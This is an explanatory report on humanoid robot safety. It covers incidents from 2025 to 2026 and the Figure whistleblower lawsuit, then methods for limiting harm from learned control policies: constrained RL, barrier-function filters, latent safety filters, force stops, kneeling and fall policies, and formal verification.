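In August 2026, a robot practising for the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing sprinted past the finish line, hit a padded wall, staggered backwards and fell. Its waist broke and threw sparks. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*, notes that footage from several angles supports the video's authenticity, although Futurism could not confirm it. Unitree's new "Superman" robot also failed to stop in time on a training run and struck an electrical box. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) lists damage to property but no injuries.

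On 22 October, Unitree's H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed side flip at a conference in Hangzhou. The company had unveiled the robot the day before and intends it for security and rescue work. Unitree gave Global Times no explanation for the failure (*Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo*, 2026). Social media users blamed both the motion algorithms and structural weakness. Both explanations could be right, because a control error can spoil a flip and a weak part can then break on landing.

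### The lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel, formerly head of product safety at Figure, has made the most serious claims about a humanoid's strength. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that he sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that Figure dismissed him days after he warned executives that its robots could fracture a human skull.

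Landymore reports in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* that Gruendel says he measured impacts from the Figure 02 robot at twenty times the threshold of pain. He estimated the force at more than twice that needed to fracture an adult skull. Twenty times the 280-newton limit for a brief impact on the chest is 5,600 newtons, so forces of this size are physically plausible. But nobody can check his comparison without the speed, the contact surface and the pain threshold he used.

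The complaint also describes a robot that malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door. Gruendel alleges that the chief engineer had a safety feature removed because he disliked how it looked. Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, calls his allegations "falsehoods" and promises to discredit them in court.

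Even if correct, the impact measurements show only how hard the robot can hit, not how likely it is to hit anyone. They would matter just as much for a robot running a fixed program.

### Was learning the cause?

Learning could contribute to an accident in two ways. If a robot keeps learning, a recent update could have changed its behaviour. Any robot with a learned controller, even one whose policy is frozen, could also respond badly to a situation missing from its training. The table shows what the reports support for the main incidents.

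| Incident | Was the policy learned? | Was someone within reach? | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjin festival, February 2025 | Unknown, and a person may have been steering | Yes, across a barrier | Robot failure, or a trip |
| H1 test, May 2025 | Unknown | Yes, an engineer | Balance correction, tether or code |
| H1 on a crane, July 2025 | Probably | Yes, technicians | Policy run with feet off the ground |
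| G1 motion test, December 2025 | Probably | Yes, an engineer | Incorrect kick |
| Chengdu, reported February 2026 | Unknown | Yes, a spectator | Unspecified malfunction |
| Shanxi dance, March 2026 | Unknown | Yes, a child | None |
| Xinjiang kick, reported June 2026 | Plausibly | Yes, a child who leaned in | Working "as intended" |
| Beijing sprint, August 2026 | Plausibly | No report of anyone hit | Failure to stop in time |
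| H2-X flip, October 2026 | Plausibly | No report of anyone hit | None from the company |

"Probably" and "plausibly" are judgements based on how developers usually build such controllers. The OECD's monitor classifies these robots as AI systems but does not settle the question. For the May 2025 case, it infers the presence of AI only from references to algorithms and balancing.

The crane accident is the best evidence that a learned policy contributed to harm. A walking policy is normally trained with the robot's feet on the ground, where pushing with a leg shifts the body in a predictable way. When the robot hangs in the air, the same command swings the leg instead and may twist the body. The policy's corrections can then cause more swinging. Researchers call this difference between training and operating conditions distribution shift. However, a hand-written balance controller that assumes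 contact with the ground could fail in much the same way, and the mistake was to switch the policy on while the robot was hanging.

In the Xinjiang case, programmed and learned movement are hard to separate. Lim describes performances in which people program the humanoids' moves. Live Science's *Humanoid robots show off creepily impressive kung-fu moves* reports that Unitree credits AI for the improvement in its 2026 festival routines. A person can choose the sequence of kicks while a policy trained in simulation works out the joint commands that keep the robot upright. But a conventional controller performing the same kick would also have hit the boy. With either kind of controller, keeping spectators out of range or stopping the routine when someone approached would probably have prevented the injury.

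The Beijing crashes could have come from training that rewarded speed and neglected braking, from a late stop command, or from a run-off area that was too short. A robot moving at 10 metres per second that slows by 3 metres per second every second needs almost 17 metres to stop. Without the robot's logs, there is no good reason to prefer one explanation over the others.

### What the record cannot show

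Incident registers include the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database, where anyone can submit reports about any kind of AI, according to *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*. The Machine Record, a private register, covers commercial robots. Its cases based on news need two independent websites as sources, but a single document from a court or regulator is enough. One entry, *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, is based on a US workplace-safety record of a 2019 accident with an industrial arm.

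None of these registers records humanoid accidents systematically. They depend on someone filming an accident, submitting it or creating an official document. heise notes that malfunctions during development do not usually reach the public. The Figure complaint alleges that the company had no formal system for recording incidents and near misses, according to DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Viral videos, on the other hand, make accidents seem more common than they are, because a robot that breaks in half gets more attention than thousands of uneventful performances.

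The number of hours that humanoids spend near people is also unknown, so nobody can calculate an injury rate. Suppose 20,000 humanoids work in public and injure four people in a year. That is one injury per 300,000 hours near people if each robot spends ten minutes a day near them, but one per 11 million hours if each spends six hours a day. Unreported injuries would raise either rate.

To compare robots that run learned policies with programmed ones, we would need these figures for both groups, along with the software version and logs from each accident. Without them, we can't infer from the small number of known injuries that learned policies are safe, or from the alarming videos that they are more dangerous than conventional controllers.

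## How can dangerous actions be prevented during and after learning?

Developers can train a policy to be cautious, check each command before the robot carries it out, and design the hardware so that a bad command does less harm. LIFT keeps random exploration inside a world model, but a robot that practises real tasks has to try unfamiliar movements on hardware, and any finished policy may handle some situations badly.

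### Limiting the average cost

Constrained RL adds a second number alongside the reward, the cost, which measures harm. The cost might be 1 each time the robot knocks something over and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays under a limit d:

maximise E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] while E[ c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … ] ≤ d

A common method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and adjusts λ during training. The algorithm raises λ while the average cost is above the limit d and lowers it while the average is below d. The engineer therefore chooses an acceptable accident rate, and the algorithm finds the penalty that produces it.

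In the cup example from the first section, the fast reach had an expected return of 7.36 and knocked over 10% of the cups, while the careful reach had an expected return of 6.69 and knocked over none. If the robot may knock over at most 2% of the cups, the best policy uses the fast reach 20% of the time and the careful reach otherwise, which gives an expected return of 6.82. Using the fast reach less often would knock over fewer cups but lower the expected return.

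An average also doesn't show how severe any single violation is. If the cost is the force above a safe level, one blow that exceeds that level by 1,000 newtons in 1,000 attempts gives the same average cost as exceeding it by 1 newton in every attempt. Setting d to zero would rule out both, as long as costs cannot be negative. But the algorithm has to estimate the average from a finite number of attempts, and 1,000 attempts without a collision are still consistent with a true collision rate of about 0.3%. The limit also applies only to the finished policy, so earlier versions can exceed it during learning.

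A limit on risk can be hard to set. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) tested SQRL, a constrained-RL method that estimates the risk that an action will lead to a violation and replaces the action if the risk is above a threshold. A simulated robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. Without SQRL, it toppled a block in 36% of 50 attempts. With a threshold of 0.1, it toppled a block in 28% of attempts and left 4% unfinished. Tightening the threshold to 0.05 lowered the toppling rate only to 22%, but the arm left 70% of attempts unfinished.

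### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function sets a condition that every command has to meet, instead of limiting an average. It is a formula, h, that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The condition says that h may fall no faster than a fixed multiple of its present value:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Suppose a robot must stay at least half a metre from a person. Then h is the distance minus 0.5 metres. With α set to 2 per second, the condition limits how fast the robot may approach:

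| Distance to the person | h | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

A robot that starts 1 metre away and always approaches as fast as the condition allows will be 0.57 metres away after one second and 0.51 metres away after two. It gets ever closer to the half-metre boundary but never crosses it.

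A safety filter applies the condition to a policy's commands and changes them as little as possible. Let v be the commanded velocity and a an arrow of length 1 that points from the person to the robot. If the command breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with

v_safe = v + (−αh − a·v) a

where a·v is the speed at which the robot would move away from the person, so it is negative when the robot approaches. Say the robot is 0.6 metres away, and the policy wants to move towards the person at 1 metre per second and sideways at 0.5. The bracket equals −0.2 + 1, or 0.8, so the filter adds 0.8 metres per second away from the person. The robot then approaches at 0.2 metres per second, and its sideways speed stays the same.

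The guarantee holds only if the filter has the person's position and the person stands still or moves in a way the filter accounts for. If a person 0.6 metres away walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the robot must back away at 0.8 metres per second to meet the filter's condition. A robot that can't step back that fast has no permitted command left.

The simple version of the condition also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A robot moving at the highest permitted speed 1 metre from a person must at first slow by 2 metres per second every second. If it can manage only 0.8, it needs 0.63 metres to stop and ends up 0.37 metres from the person. Engineers can choose a smaller α so that the robot slows down earlier and more gently, but it then also moves more slowly whenever people are around.

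### CBF-RL: a filter during training only

A filter that works only after training can leave the policy unaware of the constraint, so that it keeps proposing bad commands and the filter keeps correcting them. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, used the filter during simulated training instead. The policy proposes a command, the filter corrects it, and the simulated robot carries out the corrected version. The reward includes a penalty for proposals that needed correcting:

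r_safe = min(a·v + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖² / σ²) − 1

The first term measures how far the proposed command violates the condition, and the rest grows with the size of the correction. In the example above, with σ set to 0.5, the policy loses 1.72 points for proposing to approach at 1 metre per second, 0.14 points for proposing 0.3 metres per second, and nothing for proposing 0.2 metres per second. The policy can therefore learn to propose safe commands, and the researchers can leave the filter off the real robot.

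They measured the resulting loss in performance in a simple simulation, where a moving disc had to reach a goal without touching obstacles or walls. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random test environments.

| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
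| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

Removing the filter raised the failure rate of the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty from 1.0% to 7.3%. Without the filter, the policy trained with the filter alone did even worse than a policy trained without any protection. It had learned to depend on the filter's corrections, much as ToddlerBot learned to lean on its supporting arm.

The penalty seems to account for nearly all the caution that remains without the filter, because the penalty alone gave 91.9%, within the margin of error of 92.7%. Filtering in training did help when the disc's motion included random disturbances. Success without a runtime filter was then 91.7% with both the penalty and the training filter, and 87.6% with the penalty alone. The filter also prevented violations during training, which would matter more if training took place on a real robot.

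On a real Unitree G1, the policy controlled the 12 leg joints and had no runtime filter. When an operator's velocity command would have taken the robot into an obstacle, the robot changed its speed and walked around it. For stairs, h was the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and the next riser, so the penalty discouraged the robot from stubbing its toe. The stair training also altered the reward for lifting the feet and penalised force on the swinging foot. The G1 then climbed steps 30 centimetres high without seeing them, whereas it caught its feet and stumbled when using a policy trained without these changes. Because several things changed at once, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the barrier function. The researchers didn't report the number of trials for either task.

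The paper leaves out the filter because it needs accurate estimates of the robot's position, and real sensors are noisy. That is a real difficulty, but the policy relies on noisy sensors too. In the paper's own simulation, the safest option was to train with both the filter and the penalty, then keep the filter on after training.

### SHIELD: a filter that stays on

*SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a runtime filter that much of the same team had already built for the G1. The filter sits above the walking controller and corrects its velocity commands 100 times a second. It never changes the joint commands and doesn't require knowledge of how the controller works.

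The difficulty is that a walking robot follows velocity commands only roughly. The team recorded about six minutes of ordinary walking and trained a network to predict the difference between commanded and actual movement, including how much it varies. SHIELD subtracts the average error from each command, which makes the robot follow its instructions more closely. It then applies a step-by-step version of the barrier condition:

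predicted h at the next step − margin ≥ ρ × present h

Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1, and the margin grows with the variation in the robot's movement. In an invented example, h is 0.100 and must be at least 0.098 a hundredth of a second later, so it may fall by 0.002. Adding a margin of 0.001 halves the allowed fall and therefore the permitted approach speed.

An engineer can choose an acceptable probability of leaving the safe area within a fixed number of steps, and SHIELD calculates the ρ that achieves it. The team's simulation used ten steps, or a tenth of a second. Over longer periods, the probabilities add up. A bound of 1% for each tenth of a second reaches 100% after ten seconds and then guarantees nothing. To keep the bound at 1% for an hour, the engineer would have to choose about one in 3.6 million for each tenth of a second, and the robot would behave much more cautiously.

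The bound also assumes that the robot's movement never varies more than it did in the six minutes of recorded data, so it might not hold on a wet floor if the recording didn't include one. The proof covers only one obstacle at a time, although the filter also worked with several in practice.

In tests with fixed obstacles, a G1 following a planned path strayed from it and did not completely avoid the obstacles. With an ordinary barrier filter, the robot either collided or took almost twice as long. With SHIELD, it walked past without contact. The team also tested SHIELD outdoors, where a person with a joystick steered the robot straight at pedestrians or left it standing until someone came too close. These tests show that the filter can run on a real humanoid using the robot's own sensors, but the team reported no collision rate.

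Fine-tuning can weaken safe behavior stored only in a policy's weights, but SHIELD's separate filter stays in place after an update. However, the updated policy may follow commands differently, so the filter's model of the robot's errors could be out of date. The SHIELD tests used data collected separately for each of two walking controllers, and a cautious company would collect new data after every update.

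Neither system would have prevented the kick in Xinjiang. Both use an obstacle barrier that models the robot as a circle on the floor, and SHIELD's circle had a radius of 38 centimetres around the centre of mass. A kicking leg or an outstretched arm reaches further than that. Covering the whole body would require a barrier for each limb, and the filter would have to correct joint commands without unbalancing the robot.

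### Hazards that have no simple formula

A distance limit is easy to write down, but nobody has a formula for how hard a robot can pull on an open bag before the sweets fall out. Andrea Bajcsy's group at Carnegie Mellon University builds safety filters that use a world model to learn such hazards from camera images. They are called latent safety filters because they work on the model's latent state, a compressed representation of those images.

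The filter has two learned parts. People first label recorded images as failures or not, and a classifier, ℓ, learns to give positive values to safe states and negative ones to failures. RL then trains a value function inside the world model:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

Here z is the present latent state and z′ the predicted next one. The formula gives the lowest value of ℓ that the robot will reach if it does its best to stay safe from now on. Suppose the robot has just jerked the bag upwards. Nothing has fallen out yet, so ℓ is 0.5, but even the gentlest continuation leads to a spill, where ℓ is −0.3. V is therefore already −0.3, and the negative value means that the robot can no longer prevent the spill. This approach comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory.

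Before each movement, the filter predicts the state the proposed action would lead to. If V is comfortably above zero in that state, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the filter substitutes the action from its own safety policy. In a simulated run in which an arm knocked over two blocks, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The classifier didn't recognise the failure until step 28, when they were down.

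In the block-lifting task that SQRL handled poorly, this filter reduced toppling from 36% to 20% of attempts and left no attempt unfinished. Each method had only 50 attempts, so chance could explain part of that difference.

The group then tested the filter on a real Franka arm holding an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, including 1,000 of random movements and 150 in which people deliberately spilled the sweets. A poorly trained policy spilled some in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were of a single sweet. A well-trained policy performed equally well with and without the filter. When a person steered the arm by remote control, the filter let them swing the bag from side to side more slowly than they wanted and stopped them from yanking it upwards.

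The filter also worked with Skittles bags in other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with stiffer bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the model recognised the new bags but could not predict how they would move. They also say the filter has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong.

### When the world model is wrong

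The training recordings can't include every way of causing an accident. In one simulation, researchers trained a world model on images of a small car that had never entered a certain dangerous area. When the model had to predict what would happen there, it showed the car jumping to a safe place. A filter that relies on such a prediction will approve an action that takes the car into the dangerous area.

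Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, responded by treating ignorance as a kind of failure. Their method, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures their disagreement, u. It then replaces the classifier's value with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ε is the highest acceptable disagreement and κ sets the scale. If u is above ε, the result is negative even when the predicted image looks safe. The filter therefore steers the robot away from situations that the model can't predict, as well as from known failures. The researchers set ε using recordings they had held back from training, so that familiar movements would rarely trigger the filter.

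The test used a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the stack. The table shows the results from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a broader measure of uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

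UNISafe prevented about half of the failures but intervened far more often. The broader measure also counts randomness in how the blocks move, which more data would not remove. It prevented hardly any more failures and left over a quarter of the attempts unfinished. When a real arm playing Jenga replayed 50 movements that had brought down the tower, the tower collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the plain latent filter.

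Networks can also make the same wrong prediction, as Singh's audit of a legged-robot model showed. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) deliberately produced this failure by training a world model on a simulated car, then adding a slippery zone that made the car move 1.5 times as fast. The networks' disagreement stayed low, and the cars protected by UNISafe and two other latent filters hit an obstacle.

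Their own filter compares each prediction with what the cameras show a moment later. It uses the recent errors to set a radius q around the next predicted state ẑ, then judges the action by the worst value within that radius:

V̄ = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

If the model has been accurate, q is small and the filter rarely interferes. When the car entered the slippery zone, the errors grew, q grew with them, and the filter steered away in time. This works when errors appear before the danger. A robot that misjudges the weight of a pan may get no warning, because the first large error occurs when the pan spills. The method's mathematical guarantee limits how often the prediction error exceeds q, not how often the robot fails.

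Another approach uses training to prepare for errors. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) describes a filter that learns while a second network adds disturbances to the world model's predictions.

No method of handling uncertainty helps if the latent state leaves out information needed to judge safety. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can share the same latent state, so the filter must treat them alike. For example, a full mug and an empty one may look identical from the side. Most of the video models in an earlier section also barely captured force, so a filter that relies on images might not distinguish a light grip on someone's arm from a painful one.

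These methods are also starting to be used on humanoids. Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, trained filters that correct a G1 humanoid's velocity commands as it walks past bins. In simulation, the robot touched something in 49% of runs without a filter. The rate fell to 30% with a filter that used a camera, 20% with one that used a laser scanner, and 18% with one that used both. Adding a world model lowered the camera filter's rate slightly, to 27%, but didn't improve the other two. These figures are approximate, because a few of the reported success and collision rates add up to more than 100%, even though a run with a collision can't count as a success. Li also ran the filters on a real G1, using a separate computer for the calculations.

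A robot that touches something in nearly one run in five is not safe by ordinary standards, even if some of those contacts were very light. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) calls latent filters "indispensable empirical safeguards even without strict analytic guarantees". That seems right for spills and toppling objects, where no formula exists. For keeping a walking robot away from people, a measured distance and a barrier function give engineers a clearer condition to check.

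### Yielding, stopping and pulling back

Filters act on predictions and can miss a contact, so the hardware has to limit the damage. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that one recent trend in physical safety is compliance, the ability of a joint to give way under pressure.

Humanoid uses compliance as the first protection while its two-armed robot practises. When an arm meets something unexpected, its controller lets it yield, which lowers the force. Once a joint reaches the end of its range, it can't yield any further, and the whole force passes into the robot's structure. A stiffer arm stays further from those limits but absorbs less of an impact.

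The company therefore added a second safeguard. A sensor at the wrist measures the force and twist on the hand, and the software stops the movement as soon as the reading passes a threshold. It then replays the most recent commands in reverse, so the arm quickly retraces its path. That path is sensible because it was clear a moment earlier, although a person could have moved into it since.

A force stop begins only after contact, so the force can keep rising while the robot stops. In a hypothetical example, a rigid hand moving at half a metre per second takes 20 milliseconds to stop and travels another centimetre. Against an abdomen with the stiffness used in the last section, 10 newtons per millimetre, that adds 100 newtons. The wrist sensor also won't detect an elbow hitting someone. Humanoid describes the system mainly as a way to prevent breakage under heavy loads, and a threshold that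 protects a robot's wrist may be far too high to protect a person's face.

Because the stop is all-or-nothing, training penalises a push just below the threshold no more than a gentle one. If the harder push finishes the job sooner, discounting favours it. The robot could then learn to push just below the threshold, where a small variation in the movement is enough to cross it. A penalty that rises steadily with force would favour gentler pushes even below the threshold. But the engineers would have to decide how heavily to penalise each newton of force in each task, which is the kind of tuning Humanoid wanted to avoid.

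### Stopping a robot that needs power to stand

A standing humanoid falls when it loses power, so an emergency button that cuts power could drop it onto the person who pressed it. The usual alternative is to have the robot first return to a neutral position, such as standing with its arms at its sides. People can then attach it to a support and switch it off.

Stopping a humanoid robot can itself be dangerous if the robot is surrounded by people, standing on a slippery floor or holding an object, according to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* (2026). Changliu Liu's group at the institute worked with Siemens on a monitor called PRISM, which assesses whether a robot could still stop safely from its present state. They developed it in simulation, where they could study rare but critical situations without breaking a robot, and Siemens demonstrated it on a commercial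 humanoid a little over 1.2 metres tall. For now, PRISM warns a human operator. Yifan Sun, who led the project, says that a robot could eventually use it to avoid states from which it cannot stop safely, or to leave them quickly.

#### Kneeling

A robot can also lower itself before anything goes wrong. Digit 5, which Agility Robotics presented in September 2026, continuously watches for people and responds by moving out of the way, standing still or kneeling, according to *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026). Agility's chief technology officer says the choice depends on what kind of human presence the robot detects.

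Kneeling removes much of the energy that a fall would release. If the 70-kilogram humanoid from the earlier example covers half of its 0.8-metre drop under control, the motors absorb half of the 550 joules. A kneeling robot rests on its shins as well as its feet, so it is much less likely to topple. With a suitable design, it can also stay in place after the power goes off.

But kneeling takes time. If it takes 1.5 seconds and a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the robot has to start while the person is still 2.4 metres outside the minimum safe distance. Someone who steps out from behind a shelf may be closer than that. Kneeling also requires working motors, sensors and balance control, so it is much less reliable after a knee motor breaks or the policy starts making the robot thrash.

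#### Learning to fall

Some falls are unavoidable, but a robot can learn to fall less violently. Developers can train a falling policy in simulation, much like a walking policy. They start each attempt with the robot already too far off balance to recover and penalise high impact forces, especially at the head and other fragile parts. The robot may then learn to bend its knees early, which shortens the drop, and to land on several parts of its body in turn, which spreads the impact over a longer time. A robot can also practise getting up from the floor, as GigaBrain-WBC-0.5 did.

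A policy that controls how the robot falls needs to take over quickly, because an uncorrected lean doubles about every 0.2 seconds. If it takes over too late, the robot has no time to change how it lands, but if it takes over too early, it causes a fall that an ordinary step would have prevented.

The reward for falling also has to account for the safety of people nearby. A policy trained only to limit damage to the robot is not rewarded for avoiding people, and might even learn to land on them because a soft landing reduces the impact. To protect people, training would have to include them in the simulation and penalise contact with them far more than damage to the robot. The real robot would then have to detect where people are while its cameras are swinging towards the floor.

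## How can behaviour that nobody programmed be verified?

Verifying a robot means showing, by proof or by test, that it meets a stated requirement. For a programmed arm, the code contains most of the requirement because it specifies a path that an engineer can compare with the arm's motion. A learned policy has no such path, so someone has to write the requirement separately.

A robot should do its task, and it should stay within safe bounds even when the task goes wrong. Meeting one requirement doesn't guarantee the other, since a robot may fail safely by freezing with a cup in its hand, or hit someone while delivering the cup. Testers can judge task performance by counting successes, but they need a written safety specification to decide whether a robot broke a rule when, for example, it pushed a can it was supposed to lift.

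### Why "do not hurt anyone" is hard to specify

A computer could use positions and speeds to check the rule "while a person is within 1 metre, no part of the robot moves faster than 0.25 metres per second". But this rule would allow the robot to crush a hand slowly, and would prevent it from moving fast enough to catch someone who falls. "Do not hurt anyone" is closer to what people want, but a computer can't check it until someone defines what counts as hurting a person and what counts as the robot causing it.

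*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that neither term is easy to formalise and that people disagree about borderline cases. For example, a robot might leave a knife on a worktop, where a child picks it up an hour later, or bruise someone's arm while preventing a fall. Measurable substitutes, such as speed or force, also become less reliable when an algorithm optimises against them. A robot whose speed is limited near people may learn to save time by pressing harder.

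It helps to specify how the whole robot should behave rather than how each part should. Nobody can define correct recognition of a person in every possible camera image, but "never press on a face with more than 65 newtons" clearly specifies the outcome. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars. Engineers can write several narrow rules about distance, force, joint limits and falls, and state which harms the rules don't cover.

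### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a robot fails with probability p in each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence, the run must be so long that a robot with a failure rate of 0.1% would have at most a 5% chance of achieving it:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

The robot therefore needs 2,995 attempts without a failure. For small failure rates, the answer is close to 3/p.

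| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

At the 10,000 movements a day that Rachman and colleagues assume, 3 million would take one robot 300 days.

A single failure weakens the evidence considerably. In the 96-robot study, the flower-arranging policy succeeded in 119 of 120 attempts. The highest failure rate consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, solves

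(1 − p)¹²⁰ + 120p(1 − p)¹¹⁹ = 0.05

The left side is the probability of at most one failure, and the solution is a failure rate of about 3.9%. A policy with a measured success rate of 99.2% could fail as often as once in every 26 attempts. With one failure allowed, showing 99.9% reliability takes about 4,740 attempts instead of 2,995.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent and that conditions don't change. Suppose a company tests a robot 100 times in each of 30 kitchens, and the robot always fails in 5% of all kitchens, perhaps because of a glossy floor, but always succeeds in the others. There is a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) that none of the 30 kitchens has such a floor, in which case the robot passes all 3,000 tests. Because repeat tests in the same kitchen give the same result, the company has only 30 independent tests for this fault.

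Conditions also change after testing. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may behave more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to the cars. People may likewise step closer to a humanoid after a month without an accident.

### Comparing two policies with fewer trials

Showing that a new policy is better than an old one can take far fewer attempts than showing that it almost never fails. But testers who check the results after every attempt, and stop as soon as the new policy is ahead, will often mistake luck for improvement. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a test that accounts for repeated checks and uses more attempts when the policies are harder to tell apart. The test scores each attempt only as a success or failure.

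Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended this idea to partial scores. Their method, N-SCORE, works like a bet that the new policy is better. It starts with a stake X of 1 and updates it after each pair of attempts:

X ← X · [1 + ξ(r_new − r_old)]

The scores r lie between 0 and 1, and the bet size ξ depends only on earlier results. If the new policy is no better, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore check after every pair and declare an improvement as soon as the stake reaches 20.

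With ξ fixed at 0.5, the stake grows by half whenever the new policy succeeds and the old one fails. Eight such pairs, with none favouring the old policy, raise the stake from 1 to 25.6. If neither policy finishes the task but the new one completes 90% of it and the old one 50%, the stake grows by a fifth, whereas a pass-or-fail test would record no difference.

Snyder and colleagues note that robot-arm evaluations often involve only 10 to 60 trials. On data from more than 4,500 hardware trials and 2,000 simulated ones, the N-SCORE test needed up to 70% fewer trials than a conventional test of fixed size. However, it compares averages, so a policy that is usually gentler but occasionally strikes someone could score better on average force. Rare dangerous events therefore still need to be counted separately.

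### Proving that a robot stays within bounds

A formal proof covers every situation in a defined set, whereas testing only samples some of them. Reachability analysis starts with a range of possible states and, at each time step, calculates a range that contains every state the robot could be in next. If none of these ranges includes an unsafe state, the robot is safe for the period analysed, provided the model of its motion is right.

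Suppose a robot is between 1.0 and 1.2 metres from a wall and must stay at least 0.5 metres away. Every half second, a one-neuron controller sets the approach speed, in metres per second, to max(0, d − 0.5), where d is the distance to the wall in metres. The neuron is a ReLU, a type common in neural networks, which outputs zero when its input is negative.

| Range of distances | After 0.5 s | After 1 s |
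|---|---|---|
| True range | 0.75–0.85 m | 0.625–0.675 m |
| Simple calculation | 0.65–0.95 m | 0.425–0.875 m |
| Simple calculation on each half of the starting range | 0.70–0.90 m | 0.525–0.775 m |

The robot moves fastest when it is furthest away, but the simple calculation combines the shortest distance with the highest speed. The range it computes is therefore too wide to prove that the robot is safe after one second, even though it is. Splitting the starting range in two removes enough of these impossible combinations for the proof to succeed. Branch-and-bound tools make such splits where they help most.

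Related tools check properties of a single network without modelling the robot's motion, such as whether any sensor reading within a given range could produce a knee command that is too large. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual contest for such tools, which had eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks that year.

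Verification is difficult partly for mathematical reasons. Each ReLU in a neural network can be on or off, so a network with 100 of them has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of states. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) cites a proof that checking even one pass through such a network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. It also cites proofs that some questions about computations of unlimited length are undecidable, which means no algorithm can always answer them.

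*Closing the Loop* (2026) shows what size of system current verification tools can handle. It tests a branch-and-bound tool called CLIPPER on a standard set of 12 problems involving nine systems with neural controllers. Two of the largest are an aeroplane model with 12 state variables and an attitude-control problem with six. CLIPPER solved both, while the established tool CORA could not solve either.

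Describing the state of a humanoid with 29 joints takes about 70 numbers: an angle and a speed for each joint, plus 12 for the position, orientation and motion of its body. Splitting each number's range in half gives 4,096 cases for the aeroplane's 12 numbers and about 10²¹ for the humanoid. Good verification tools avoid most of these splits, but a walking robot is still far more complex than the aeroplane.

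The proof also needs a model of contact. If each foot has four corners that can each stick, slide or leave the floor, two feet have 6,561 combinations, and the forces can change abruptly between them. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) call an exact calculation of this kind for humanoids "analytically intractable and numerically prohibitive". A proof that assumes a friction coefficient of at least 0.6 also doesn't apply on a wet tile with a coefficient of 0.3.

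### Guaranteed safe AI and the objection to it

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to extend such guarantees to powerful AI systems under the name "guaranteed safe AI". A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including the uncertainty in that description. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier has to prove that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or set an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

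Engineers could write parts of this proposal's world model by hand, and the model does not have to be a neural network. The verifier can check individual outputs before they take effect, instead of analysing every weight in the policy. For a humanoid, it might check a planned reach before the arm moves. If a balance policy acts 50 times a second, the verifier would have only 20 milliseconds to check each command.

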